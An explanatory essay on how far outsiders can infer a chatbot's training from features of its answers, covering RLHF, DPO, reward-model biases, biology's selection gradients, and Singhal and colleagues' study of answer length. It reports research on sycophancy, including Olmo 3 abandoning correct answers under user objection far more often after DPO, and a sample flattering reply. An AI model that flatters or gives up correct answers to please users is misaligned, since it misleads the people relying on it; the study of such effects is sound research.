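# Inferring past selection pressure from features of AI model outputs

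## The inference and the stages of training it is about

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often give longer, more confident and more flattering answers than people do. People who judge such answers often prefer them, and many developers train their models on judgments of that kind. Outsiders may therefore be tempted to infer how a model was trained from how it writes. They often have little other evidence, because most developers publish only parts of how they made a model.

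*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite plain answers, amplifying one property at a time. One of the rewritten answers replies to the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" It opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", calls it "truly amazing" how well exercise and good health go together, and ends on the user's "insightful question". It uses two dozen words where the plain version used nine, expresses no doubt and adds no information. It would be a mistake to infer from this reply that the model had been rewarded for flattery, because the flattery came from an instruction. The reply is very weak evidence about anything raters once rewarded.

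### The argument

Spelled out, the inference has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The model's outputs show an excess of some feature. A feature is any measurable property of an answer, such as its length, its stated confidence or the rate of a given word. The excess is the amount by which the outputs exceed a stated baseline.
2. Raters prefer answers with more of the feature. A rater is a person, or a model standing in for one, who judges which of several answers is better.
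3. Training on raters' choices increases whatever raters prefer.
4. Therefore the developer trained the model on raters' choices, and that training selected the feature.

The argument offers an explanation of the excess, and its strength depends on how well rival explanations account for it. The three premises do not entail the conclusion, because all of them could be true of a model trained without raters if something else produced the excess.

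The second premise has considerable support. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises earlier findings that automatic evaluators favour longer responses, that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are, and that raters prefer responses that agree with the user. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, similarly warns that people may prefer longer and more confident answers even when they are no better. But the effect can be small. In the preference data used in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the chosen answers were on average about three words longer than the rejected ones.

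Who the raters are also matters a lot, so a claim that raters prefer a feature is incomplete unless it specifies which raters and by how much. Bharadwaj and colleagues built counterfactual pairs, in which two answers differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, having more of the feature correlated slightly negatively with the human choices (−0.12) and clearly positively with those of a strong automatic scorer (+0.36). Language models acting as judges picked the flattering version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a company's report on its own study of more than 100,000 human comparisons, states that people reward substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, but that the pooled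 judgments still teach a model to flatter.

### Where a feature can enter

A chatbot is trained in several stages, only some of which involve raters. Selection pressure can occur at any stage. It is any step in making a model that favours answers, or whole models, with more of a particular feature, whether or not anyone intended it.

Developers first train a model to predict text. They split a vast body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model until it assigns high probability to each next token. The result is a base model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how a base model responds. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush and then a run of loosely related names, dates and calendar facts, much like the stray text around a web page. Tülu 3 405B, an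 assistant built on the same base model, replies with two sentences about Bush and his terms of office.

Any feature that is common in the text can enter at this stage, before anyone has judged an answer. Developers may also add text that looks like chatbot output. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with the data and intermediate versions of every stage. The developers deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in a late phase of the base model's training.

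The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate chosen example answers. The pressure at this stage comes from the person or model that wrote the examples. For the chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues replaced example answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from the newer GPT-4.1. Olmo could therefore pick up a habit of GPT-4.1 by imitation. If raters had instilled that habit, they would have been OpenAI's raters, judging a model other than Olmo.

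Preference training puts comparisons in the place of examples. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. From many such choices the developer can train a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

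When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer either one. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. If raters pick the longer answer somewhat more often than not, the model can fit their choices better by adding a little to the score for length, whatever the raters' reasons were. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists biases that researchers have found in reward models, including overconfidence, agreement with the user, the position of an answer and redundant whitespace.

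In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the reference model, the version that existed just before RLHF. The penalty's strength, β, appears in the formula that links rewards to outputs. The model's manner can still change markedly under this penalty. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, a 2024 blog post, points out that models have enough parameters to change substantially and still satisfy the constraint.

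Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It trains on pairs of answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected", and makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, again measured against the reference model. Lambert's *Beyond “Just Style”* prints two answers from Tülu 3 70B to a request to explain RLHF, one from after SFT and one from after DPO. The earlier answer is four paragraphs of prose. The later one has similar content but is longer, with bold labels, a numbered list of five techniques, and lists of applications and challenges, even though the DPO variant used was meant to control length. This is a single pair of samples, so it illustrates the change but does not measure it.

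A model can mark the pairs instead of people, and some pairs need no rater at all. According to Interconnects, GPT-4 judged the pairs in most of the popular preference datasets of the time, with a known bias towards longer answers and text like its own. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues made many of the pairs without a judge by having a large model, Qwen3-32B, write every chosen answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, write every rejected answer. They call this delta learning.

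A newer stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers, either by comparing a final number with the answer key or by running the code the model wrote. No rater takes part in these checks, but a feature that helps the model reach correct answers can still grow. The same stage can also include a rater. For the reasoning models of the Olmo 3 family, it also covered general chat, where a language model judged the responses and so counts as a rater in the sense used here.

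The last kind of selection acts on whole models. Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at particular moments, and developers must choose one. Ettinger and colleagues ranked their checkpoints by average benchmark score, then considered answer length and the results of a "vibe test", their name for an informal trial of the model. They report that these trials almost uniformly favoured the shorter, more direct model, and they accepted some loss of benchmark performance at the DPO stage to get it. Commercial developers make such choices repeatedly. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had received five major updates since launch. Each update could favour one style of answering over another, even if no individual answer had ever been rewarded for that style.

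### Four separate conclusions

The inference's conclusion combines several claims that need different evidence. One is that raters' judgments entered the training at all. Another is that the developer used a particular method, such as RLHF rather than DPO. A stronger claim is that the feature itself raised the reward, rather than merely accompanying something else that did. People often also claim that the developer intended the result.

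In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. They used 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions and eleven objections, such as "That's wrong!" The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, and it stayed at about 32% through the final stage. An outsider who saw only the finished model might wrongly conclude that raters had rewarded agreement.

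The published recipe confirms that the developer used preference training, but raters account for the smaller part of the rise. When Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage using only the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged, they got less than half of the increase. With only the delta-learning pairs, which nobody had judged, the rate reached 35%, higher than with the full dataset. When they reversed the marks on those pairs, so that the tiny model's answers counted as chosen, the rate fell to 0.6%, which shows that the marks caused the rise.

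It is harder to say whether agreement itself raised the reward. Blank and colleagues searched the roughly 260,000 pairs and found only eleven in which a user corrected a fact, and none in which a model wrongly gave way to the user, so no pair rewarded the behaviour directly. They propose that DPO teaches whatever distinguishes the model that wrote the chosen answers (Qwen3-32B) from the model that wrote the rejected ones (Qwen3-0.6B), and the first gives way 22.5 times as often as the second. Across 15 models that they trained on answers from different pairs of models, the logarithm of that ratio accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the result (R² = 0.76). This is good evidence for their explanation, but larger models tend both to write better answers and to give way more, so it is difficult to separate the effect of agreement from the effects of other differences between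 the paired models.

Knowing the training method is not enough to support the inference either. Tülu 3 8B also went through DPO, on pairs that a GPT model had judged, and it gave way slightly less often after that stage.

Ettinger and colleagues wanted the two answers to differ in quality, and Blank and colleagues describe the transfer of agreement as unintended. The pressure toward longer answers in the data went directly against the developer's intention. The chosen answers tended to be much longer than the rejected ones, so Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs. They did not want any excess wordiness that remained after this filter.

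### The choice of baseline

Whether a model appears to overproduce a feature can depend on the baseline chosen for comparison. Human text is the obvious baseline, and comparisons with it tend to find large differences. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models with human writing. Twelve of them overproduced numbered lists, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's small chat model, differed significantly from the human texts on 22 of 24 stylistic features. But such differences reflect the combined effect of every stage of training, from the choice of web pages onwards.

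The base model is a better baseline than human writing for judging what later training did. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared that same Llama chat model with its own base model on ten essay topics. The base model's essays contained 28 pieces of markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold type, and the chat model's contained five. The base model also used four em dashes, and the chat model used none. Comparing chatbots with people shows an excess of formatting to explain, but comparing this chatbot with its base model shows a reduction. That change of direction matters here, even though the two studies used different tasks and ten essays is a small sample.

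Base models aren't clean baselines, though. According to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), OpenAI's davinci-002 was the last model in its comparison whose training text contained no output from earlier language models. A feature that raters selected for in one generation of chatbots can therefore appear in the next generation's base models and look like a natural property of text.

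A feature can also be partly present in the base model and grow later. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares a base model with its chat version by measuring the strength of their attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. In one group, the ten heads that were strongest in the chat version had an average effect of 0.116 there and 0.051 in the base model. This difference probably overstates the change because the heads were chosen for their strength in the chat version. The slope fitted to the whole group was 1.33.

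An earlier version of the same model is the most informative baseline when the developer has published one, because it can isolate a single stage of training. The finished Olmo 3 chat model has a large excess of agreement over its SFT checkpoint and practically none over its DPO checkpoint. A rival model is the least informative baseline. Qwen3-32B gives in far more than Qwen3-0.6B, but the gap may be due as much to size as to any difference in what their makers rewarded. Two chatbots that learned from the same teacher may also share an excess of agreement, which a comparison between them would miss.

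### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence can strengthen or defeat the inference. Checkpoints from successive stages show when a feature became more common. Counterfactual pairs test whether raters, or a reward model, favour the feature itself or something that usually comes with it. Retraining with altered rewards or reversed scores tests whether the suspected pressure was necessary. Models that were never trained on raters' judgments show whether the feature can develop without them. Word counts in human writing from before and after chatbots arrived provide a dated baseline. Developers' disclosures can confirm or refute a guess about the training. In some experiments, researchers deliberately trained a model to have a particular objective, so they could check an investigator's guess against it.

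## How selection moves a feature, and what outputs can show

The arithmetic of selection is simplest for RLHF with a KL penalty. For a given prompt x, training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL,

where KL is the average, over the trained model's answers, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to the prompt, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability of giving the same answer. Logarithms are natural ones throughout.

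Exactly one set of probabilities maximises this quantity. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it as

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where r(x, y) is the reward and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the maximum, one can rewrite the objective as β log Z(x), which training cannot change, minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the distribution in the formula. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide.

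So each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this as Bayes's rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. An answer that the reference model almost never gave can therefore stay rare even if it gets a high reward.

Suppose the reference model gives a long answer 20% of the time, every long answer scores one point more than every short one, and β is 0.5. The odds of a long answer then rise by a factor of exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, from 0.25 to 1.85, so about 65% of answers are now long.

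Other histories lead to the same 65%. A reference model that already gave long answers 65% of the time would still do so after training that ignored length. One that started at 40% would reach 65% with a reward advantage of about half a point. Doubling both the reward and β makes no difference, because only their ratio enters the formula. An outsider who sees only the finished model can't tell which of these histories produced it.

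Selection for long answers may also happen after training. In best-of-N sampling, a service draws N answers from the model, scores them, and shows the user the highest-scoring one. If long answers always outscored short ones and the model wrote them 20% of the time, users would see a long answer 67% of the time with five draws (1 − 0.8⁵), even if training had never favoured length.

The size of an excess is also a poor guide to the size of the reward. With the same one-point advantage and the same β, a feature found in 1% of the reference model's answers rises to 7%, while one found in 50% rises to 88%.

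### Working backwards to the reward

Someone who has both models can do much better. Rafailov and colleagues take logarithms of the formula and rearrange it:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing answers to the same prompt. In the example, the log ratio times β is 0.5 × log(0.65/0.2) = 0.59 for long answers and 0.5 × log(0.35/0.8) = −0.41 for short ones. The difference is 1.0, which matches the advantage assumed for long answers.

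The prompt-only term limits what anyone can recover. If a developer added ten points to every answer to one prompt, neither the predicted choices of raters nor the best model would change. The inversion can therefore show that training favoured one answer to a medical question over another, but not that training scored medical answers higher than legal ones. DPO relies on this inversion, using β times the log ratio in place of a reward model's score.

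The inversion requires both models, so an investigator without the reference model has to guess what it wrote. If the investigator in the example assumed 10% long answers, perhaps because people write that many, the estimated advantage would be 1.4 points instead of the true 1 point. If the investigator assumed 65%, the estimate would be zero. Without β, the investigator learns only the ratio of reward to β, which is enough to rank answers but not to tell how large the rewards were. Even developers sometimes lack the model that produced their preference data, and in that case Rafailov and colleagues train a stand-in on the chosen answers. Such a stand-in would be a poor choice for an investigator because it has already learned what the raters liked, so a comparison with it would tend to understate the reward.

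An outsider who can only collect text can count how often a feature appears, but cannot see the probability of each answer. The feature's odds change by a factor equal to the average of exp(r/β) among answers that have the feature, divided by the same average among answers that lack it. That factor includes the reward for everything that tends to accompany the feature.

Training must also have come close to its optimum. If the developer in the example had stopped when the share of long answers reached 40%, the inversion would give an advantage of 0.49, about half the true value. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that commonly used algorithms optimise approximations to this objective, so some error of this kind is likely.

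The hardest requirement to check is that the developer used this objective. The inversion produces a "reward" for any pair of models. Suppose a developer used only supervised fine-tuning on example answers, 65% of which were long, and the model imitated them perfectly. The calculation would again give a one-point advantage for length, though nobody had scored any answers. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that every language model is optimal for some reward function that scores its tokens one at a time. Finding a reward that fits a model's outputs is therefore no evidence that anyone used one in training.

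A correct inversion also does not identify who or what gave the reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* points out that the same formula holds for raters' preferences and for automatic checks of correctness; only the source of r differs. Algorithms that estimate a model's objective from its checkpoints are subject to the same limits.

### Features that move together

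Many features, such as length, are matters of degree, so it helps to ask how the average moves. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that at the optimum the average amount of a feature g changes by exactly

Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z(x),

with the covariance taken over the reference model's answers. When r/β is small, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is approximately

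Cov(g, r) / β.

In the example of long answers, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.16. With a strong penalty, β = 5, the approximation gives a rise of 3.2 percentage points, and the exact rise is 3.4. With β = 0.5, the approximation gives 32 points and the exact rise is 45, so the approximation is accurate only when selection is weak.

Selection cannot move a feature that does not vary among the reference model's answers, because that feature has no covariance with the reward. Shapira and colleagues apply this to agreement with a user's mistake. If the reference model answers correctly almost regardless of what the user believes, the reward has very little agreement to amplify.

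They also tested whether the sign of the reward gap predicts the direction of change. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As N increased in best-of-N sampling, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as predicted. This is decent evidence for the covariance rule, though it tests selection among finished answers more directly than it tests training. The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so anyone who claims that "the reward favours agreement" needs to specify the prompts.

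A majority preference among raters does not settle the direction of change either. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few heavy losses can outweigh many mild wins. For example, 85% of answers with lists might be slightly better than a plain answer, so that raters choose them 62% of the time, while the other 15% are so much worse that raters choose them 1% of the time. Raters would then prefer the list in 53% of comparisons, but lists would have the lower average reward under the Bradley–Terry model. Weak training (β = 10) would lower the odds of a list by about 1%. Stronger training (β = 0.5) would more than double them, because the bad lists would almost disappear and the good ones would multiply. The second and third premises of the inference omit this complication, since weak training can reduce a feature that raters prefer.

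A feature can increase without being rewarded if it is correlated with a feature that is. This is called a correlated response. Suppose the reward depends only on length and rises by 0.1 for each standard deviation of extra length, with β = 0.5. Average length then rises by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 standard deviations. If the number of list items has a correlation of 0.6 with length among the reference model's answers, its covariance with the reward is 0.06, so its average rises by 0.06/0.5 = 0.12 standard deviations. An outsider would find an excess of lists, might well find raters who like lists, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the reward favored lists directly.

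### Separating direct from correlated selection

Biologists have worked on this problem for decades, because selection on one trait of an animal usually shifts others. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives a common form for natural selection and many learning algorithms, in which one component of the change in average traits is a covariance matrix multiplied by a set of regression coefficients. In preference training, the reference model's answers correspond to the population, and exp(r/β)/Z(x) corresponds to relative fitness. Frank states that the law is a way of partitioning change, not an empirical hypothesis. It justifies borrowing the biologists' tools, but it cannot show that any particular model went through selection.

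The most useful of those tools comes from *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983). The method requires the shift in each trait's average, s, and the matrix P of the traits' variances and covariances before selection. Multiplying s by the inverse of P gives the selection gradients, which measure each trait's effect on fitness with the other measured traits held constant.

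In the example of length and lists, both measured in standard deviations, the calculation is short:

length: (0.2 − 0.6 × 0.12) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.2

lists: (0.12 − 0.6 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0

The method correctly assigns all the selection to length.

In real data, correlation between traits can even reverse the apparent direction of selection. Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, goes through an example from Lande and Arnold, in which 94 stink bugs were collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm and 39 were alive. Survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the gradient for thorax size was +0.58, so a larger thorax helped a bug survive if its other measurements stayed the same. Selection also favored smaller wings, with a gradient of −0.74, and wing size had a correlation of 0.71 with thorax size, so selection on wings contributed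 −0.53 to the thorax's shift. Two other body parts together contributed about −0.12, which made the total slightly negative.

The method can correct only for traits that someone measured. Suppose raters reward thoroughness, which nobody has measured, as strongly as they rewarded length in the earlier example, and thoroughness has a correlation of 0.7 with length and 0.5 with lists. Length then rises by 0.14 standard deviations and lists by 0.10. The regression on those two features gives a gradient of 0.125 for length and 0.025 for lists. The true value is zero for both, and more data would make the estimates more precise without moving them closer to zero.

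Field biologists regularly face this problem. *Evolutionary stasis of a heritable morphological trait in a wild fish population* reports a 94.2% posterior probability that unmeasured traits or conditions had biased the estimate of selection on female body size. An investigator can also control for too much. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* gives the example of leg length, which affects running speed, which affects escape from predators. If a regression includes speed, leg length may appear to have no effect, even though longer legs help the animal escape. Lists could likewise appear to have no effect in a regression that included a readability score, if raters liked lists because they made answers easier to read.

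Experiments avoid much of this trouble. Svensson's 2023 review, *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, describes the long-tailed widowbird of Africa. Males with long tails might win more mates because females like the tails, or because males in good condition both grow long tails and win mates. Malte Andersson cut and glued tails to change their length, and found that longer tails increased mating success. Similarly, a counterfactual pair isolates the effect of one feature of a chatbot's answer.

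The closest parallel to this inference about models is in biology, where researchers have tried to infer past selection from present differences. Holsinger describes Stevan Arnold's comparison of garter snakes from inland and coastal California. The inland snakes had about 16 more body vertebrae and 10 more tail vertebrae. Arnold could estimate the cumulative selection needed to produce these differences by running the equation backwards, with the genetic covariances in place of P. By these estimates, direct selection accounts for 91% of the difference in body vertebrae but only 51% of the difference in tail vertebrae, and the other 49% is a correlated response to selection on the body.

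Holsinger's caveats would apply almost unchanged to a chatbot. The calculation assumes that the covariances stayed constant and that selection caused the difference, but isolated populations also drift apart by chance. Strong selection over a short time can also give the same result as weak selection over a long one. Similarly, a large reward under a large β can produce the same outputs in a trained model as a small reward under a small β.

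### Preferences without a history, and by-products

Work on animals gives reason to be cautious about treating the second premise of the inference, that raters prefer the feature, as evidence about training. In the mid-twentieth century the ethologist Niko Tinbergen found that herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands. No gull has a bill like that, so the chicks' preference extended well beyond what selection on gulls' bills had produced.

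Male swordtail fish have a long coloured extension of the tail fin, called a sword, which males of the related platyfish lack. Alexandra Basolo gave male platyfish artificial swords and found that females preferred males that had them. She concluded that the preference was older than the sword. If so, a population can have a preference for a trait that has never been selected in it, and raters could similarly prefer a feature that no developer's training has yet rewarded.

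According to *The Genetic Basis Underpinning Sexually Selected Traits across Different Animal Lineages*, family trees of the fish's genus suggest that its common ancestor had a sword and that platyfish lost it more than once. The females' preference could then be a remnant of earlier selection. However, *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* concludes that later analyses have continued to support Basolo's view that the preference came first.

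It is also unclear what the females prefer. Rosenthal and Evans (1998), in *Female preference for swords in Xiphophorus helleri*, attribute the preference to a bias for large apparent size, which a sword increases. Size may not fully explain the preference, since females of a more distant relative, *Priapella olmecae*, respond more strongly to sword length than to body size. A similar question arises in studies of raters, who may choose longer answers because they want something that usually comes with length.

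In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused fellow biologists of dividing an organism into separate traits and inventing a story about the usefulness of each. Their example was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. The mosaics there fit so well that the spaces look designed for them, but the spaces are a by-product of building a dome on arches. The same objection applies to explaining the length of a chatbot's answers, its lists and its compliments by three separate rewards.

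Svensson recounts that Lande and Arnold offered their regression as a constructive reply to critics of research on adaptation, because biologists could measure selection instead of imagining it. Alan Grafen, a theoretical biologist who thought biologists were right to ask what a trait is for, objected in 1988 that the regression detects only selection now in progress. He argued that biologists who want to learn why a butterfly has spots on its wings should add or remove spots and see what happens. Svensson replies that the distinction is less clear than Grafen supposed, because a trait that is useful at its present value is under selection to stay there.

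Grafen's distinction seems to me more damaging for chatbots than for butterflies.

Testing today's raters shows what they would reward, but the raters who judged a model's training data may have been different people with different instructions, or another model.

### How much an excess should count

An excess is still evidence that training rewarded a feature, and Bayes's rule gives a rough idea of how strong that evidence is. Suppose, using invented figures, that an investigator puts the chance that training rewarded a feature at 30% before looking at any outputs. Suppose also that 80% of rewarded features show an excess over human text, and that 40% of unrewarded features do too, because of the web pages in the training data, imitation or correlated responses. Out of 100 such features, 30 are rewarded and 24 of those show an excess. Of the 70 unrewarded features, 28 show an excess. If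 a feature shows an excess, the probability that training rewarded it is therefore 24/52, or 46%, up from 30%.

That is a modest increase from 30%, and even 40% may be too high. The small Llama chat model described earlier differed from human writing on nearly every stylistic feature compared, and its developer probably did not reward most of those differences separately.

The investigator could instead compare the model with its base model. Many unrewarded features will be as common in the base model as in the chatbot, so they will no longer show an excess. If this cuts the share of unrewarded features that show an excess from 40% to 10%, only 7 of the 70 still do, and the probability that a feature showing an excess was rewarded rises to 24/31, or 77%. The better baseline will probably miss some rewarded features as well. If it detects 60% of them where the old one detected 80%, the probability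 is 72%, which is still a large improvement, mostly because there are fewer false alarms.

All of this assumes that the investigator chose the feature in advance. More often, people notice a feature because it stands out, or search thousands of words and report the most striking ones. In those cases, the starting probability of 30% is far too high. Suppose training rewarded 10 words out of 5,000. With the better baseline, the search flags 8 of the 10, along with 499 of the other 4,990, so training rewarded only 1.6% of the flagged words.

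Even if none of the 5,000 words differed between the two models, chance alone would make the largest apparent excess about 3.7 standard errors on average, assuming independent measurements. For a single word chosen beforehand, an excess that large would turn up by chance about once in 10,000 tries. Reporting only the top of the list is of limited help, because the order depends on the measure. A rise from 1% to 7% ranks above a rise from 50% to 88% by ratio, but below it by percentage-point gain (6 points against 38).

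Measuring the chosen words again in fresh answers removes most of the flukes. It doesn't remove words that are common for some other reason, such as their frequency in the example answers used for fine-tuning, because their excess is real and will appear again. For a word found by search to have a 50% chance of being one that training rewarded, the evidence would have to be about 500 times as likely for a rewarded word as for an unrewarded one. An excess alone will rarely be evidence that strong, so an investigator who finds a word this way needs another kind of evidence, such as a test of whether the reward model scores an answer higher when the word is added.

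## Long answers after preference training

Length is one of the most studied features of chatbot answers because it is easy to count. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) compared answers from ten chat models with the target answers in several datasets, and in most cases the models wrote substantially more. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues ran the fullest early test of whether preference training causes this excess. They did the training themselves, so they could compare each model with its own reference model.

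Singhal and colleagues used three datasets of paired answers, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. In WebGPT (19,600 examples), human raters compared long answers to open-ended questions. In Stack (100,000 pairs), upvotes determined which answer to a technical question on StackExchange was marked as preferred. In RLCD (40,000 pairs), a language model wrote both replies in a conversation, one of them under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and the other reply was marked as preferred. On each dataset, they trained a reward model, then used it for RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through SFT.

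| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the marks | human raters | upvotes | instructions to the writing model |
| Mean tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Mean tokens after DPO instead | 164 | 248 | 68 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model: ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate: RLHF with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
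| Win rate: longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Answers grew longer in all three settings, under both RLHF and DPO. The Stack answers reached the experimenters' limit of about 256 tokens, so they might have grown further without it. The RLCD answers grew even though, as in delta learning, nobody had compared the two replies in any pair.

### Comparing answers of equal length

RLHF raised both the average reward and the length of answers. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after training by length into bins 20 tokens wide. They then measured the gain in reward within each bin and averaged these gains, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

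Suppose short answers score 0 and long answers score 1, both before and after training, and training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%. The average reward rises by 0.6, but the average within each length bin doesn't change, so the whole gain comes from writing long answers more often.

On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 at equal length, which is the 2% in the table. That figure is uncertain because few answers from before training were as long as those from after it. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the mean length rose only to 120 tokens, so the lengths before and after training overlapped more. In that case 15% of the gain remained at equal length, though the total gain was much smaller (0.20). Length probably accounts for most of the gain on WebGPT, though perhaps not for 98% of it. The share on Stack is high partly because the length limit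 left little room to earn reward by writing more.

This comparison doesn't show why the reward model scored long answers higher. If the model scored answers higher for extra facts, and longer answers contained more of them, the calculation would still count the gain as an effect of length.

### Rewarding length alone

Singhal and colleagues next replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

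reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|,

where L is a target. On WebGPT L was 156 tokens, so an answer of 78 tokens scored 0.5, one of 156 tokens scored 1, and anything longer lost points again. The model trained on this formula beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. With 500 test questions the sampling error is about two points, so these two results are indistinguishable.

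Twelve simulated raters built on OpenAI models judged these comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues warn that the raters may themselves favour longer answers. If so, a model trained to write more would win even if its answers were no better.

As a control, the experimenters drew eight answers from the SFT model and submitted the longest. On WebGPT, these answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons. Answers from the model trained on length were shorter, averaging 118 tokens, but won 56%, so the judges weren't simply picking the longer answer. On Stack, however, the longest of eight won 57%, nearly as often as either trained model, so a preference for length could explain all the results there.

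Something other than length must have improved in the WebGPT answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. Repetitive padding would have moved the model far from its reference model, so it could gain length with a smaller penalty by writing more descriptively. When the researchers removed the penalty, the answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%. If they are right, the better description was a correlated response to a reward for length.

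### Where the pressure came from

Singhal and colleagues changed one part of the pipeline at a time to find the source of the pressure. Changes to the reinforcement learning step reversed only part of the increase in length. On WebGPT, a stronger KL penalty, rescaled rewards and the removal of long outputs from training each cut the mean length from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, still above the original 100. A direct penalty on length made training fail on WebGPT and Stack.

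The reward model mattered more. Among eight answers to the same WebGPT question, its score correlated with length at 0.72 on average. The raters had a much weaker preference for length, choosing the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs. Singhal and colleagues followed the reward models through several rounds of training to find out why. On most pairs, the models never became confident either way. Where they did, they mostly favoured the longer answer, even when the raters had chosen the shorter one. Length seems to have been one of the few patterns the models could learn easily. Larger reward models, with 13 billion parameters, were only slightly more accurate.

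The experimenters also balanced the data, discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13. Accuracy at predicting the raters' choices also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is worse than always choosing the longer answer. Some loss was inevitable because length did help predict those choices, but a reward model that had learned much else from the data should have done better.

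Balancing worked best on Stack. The reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, but RLHF with it produced answers of 148 tokens, down from 203 before training. The simulated raters preferred these short answers to those from ordinary RLHF in 57% of comparisons. Any bias the raters had towards length would have lowered that figure, so it is the most convincing win rate in the study. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation (0.67 to 0.62), and the answers still grew from 59 tokens to 82.

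Even a reward model that reproduced the raters' slight preference exactly could have had a large effect. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 55.7% preference corresponds to a lead of 0.23 points. If every answer were either long or short, and β were 0.04 as in these experiments, fully optimised training would multiply the odds of a long answer by about 300. With β at 0.12, the factor would be about 7. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but the calculation shows why a small preference among raters needn't produce a small excess in the outputs.

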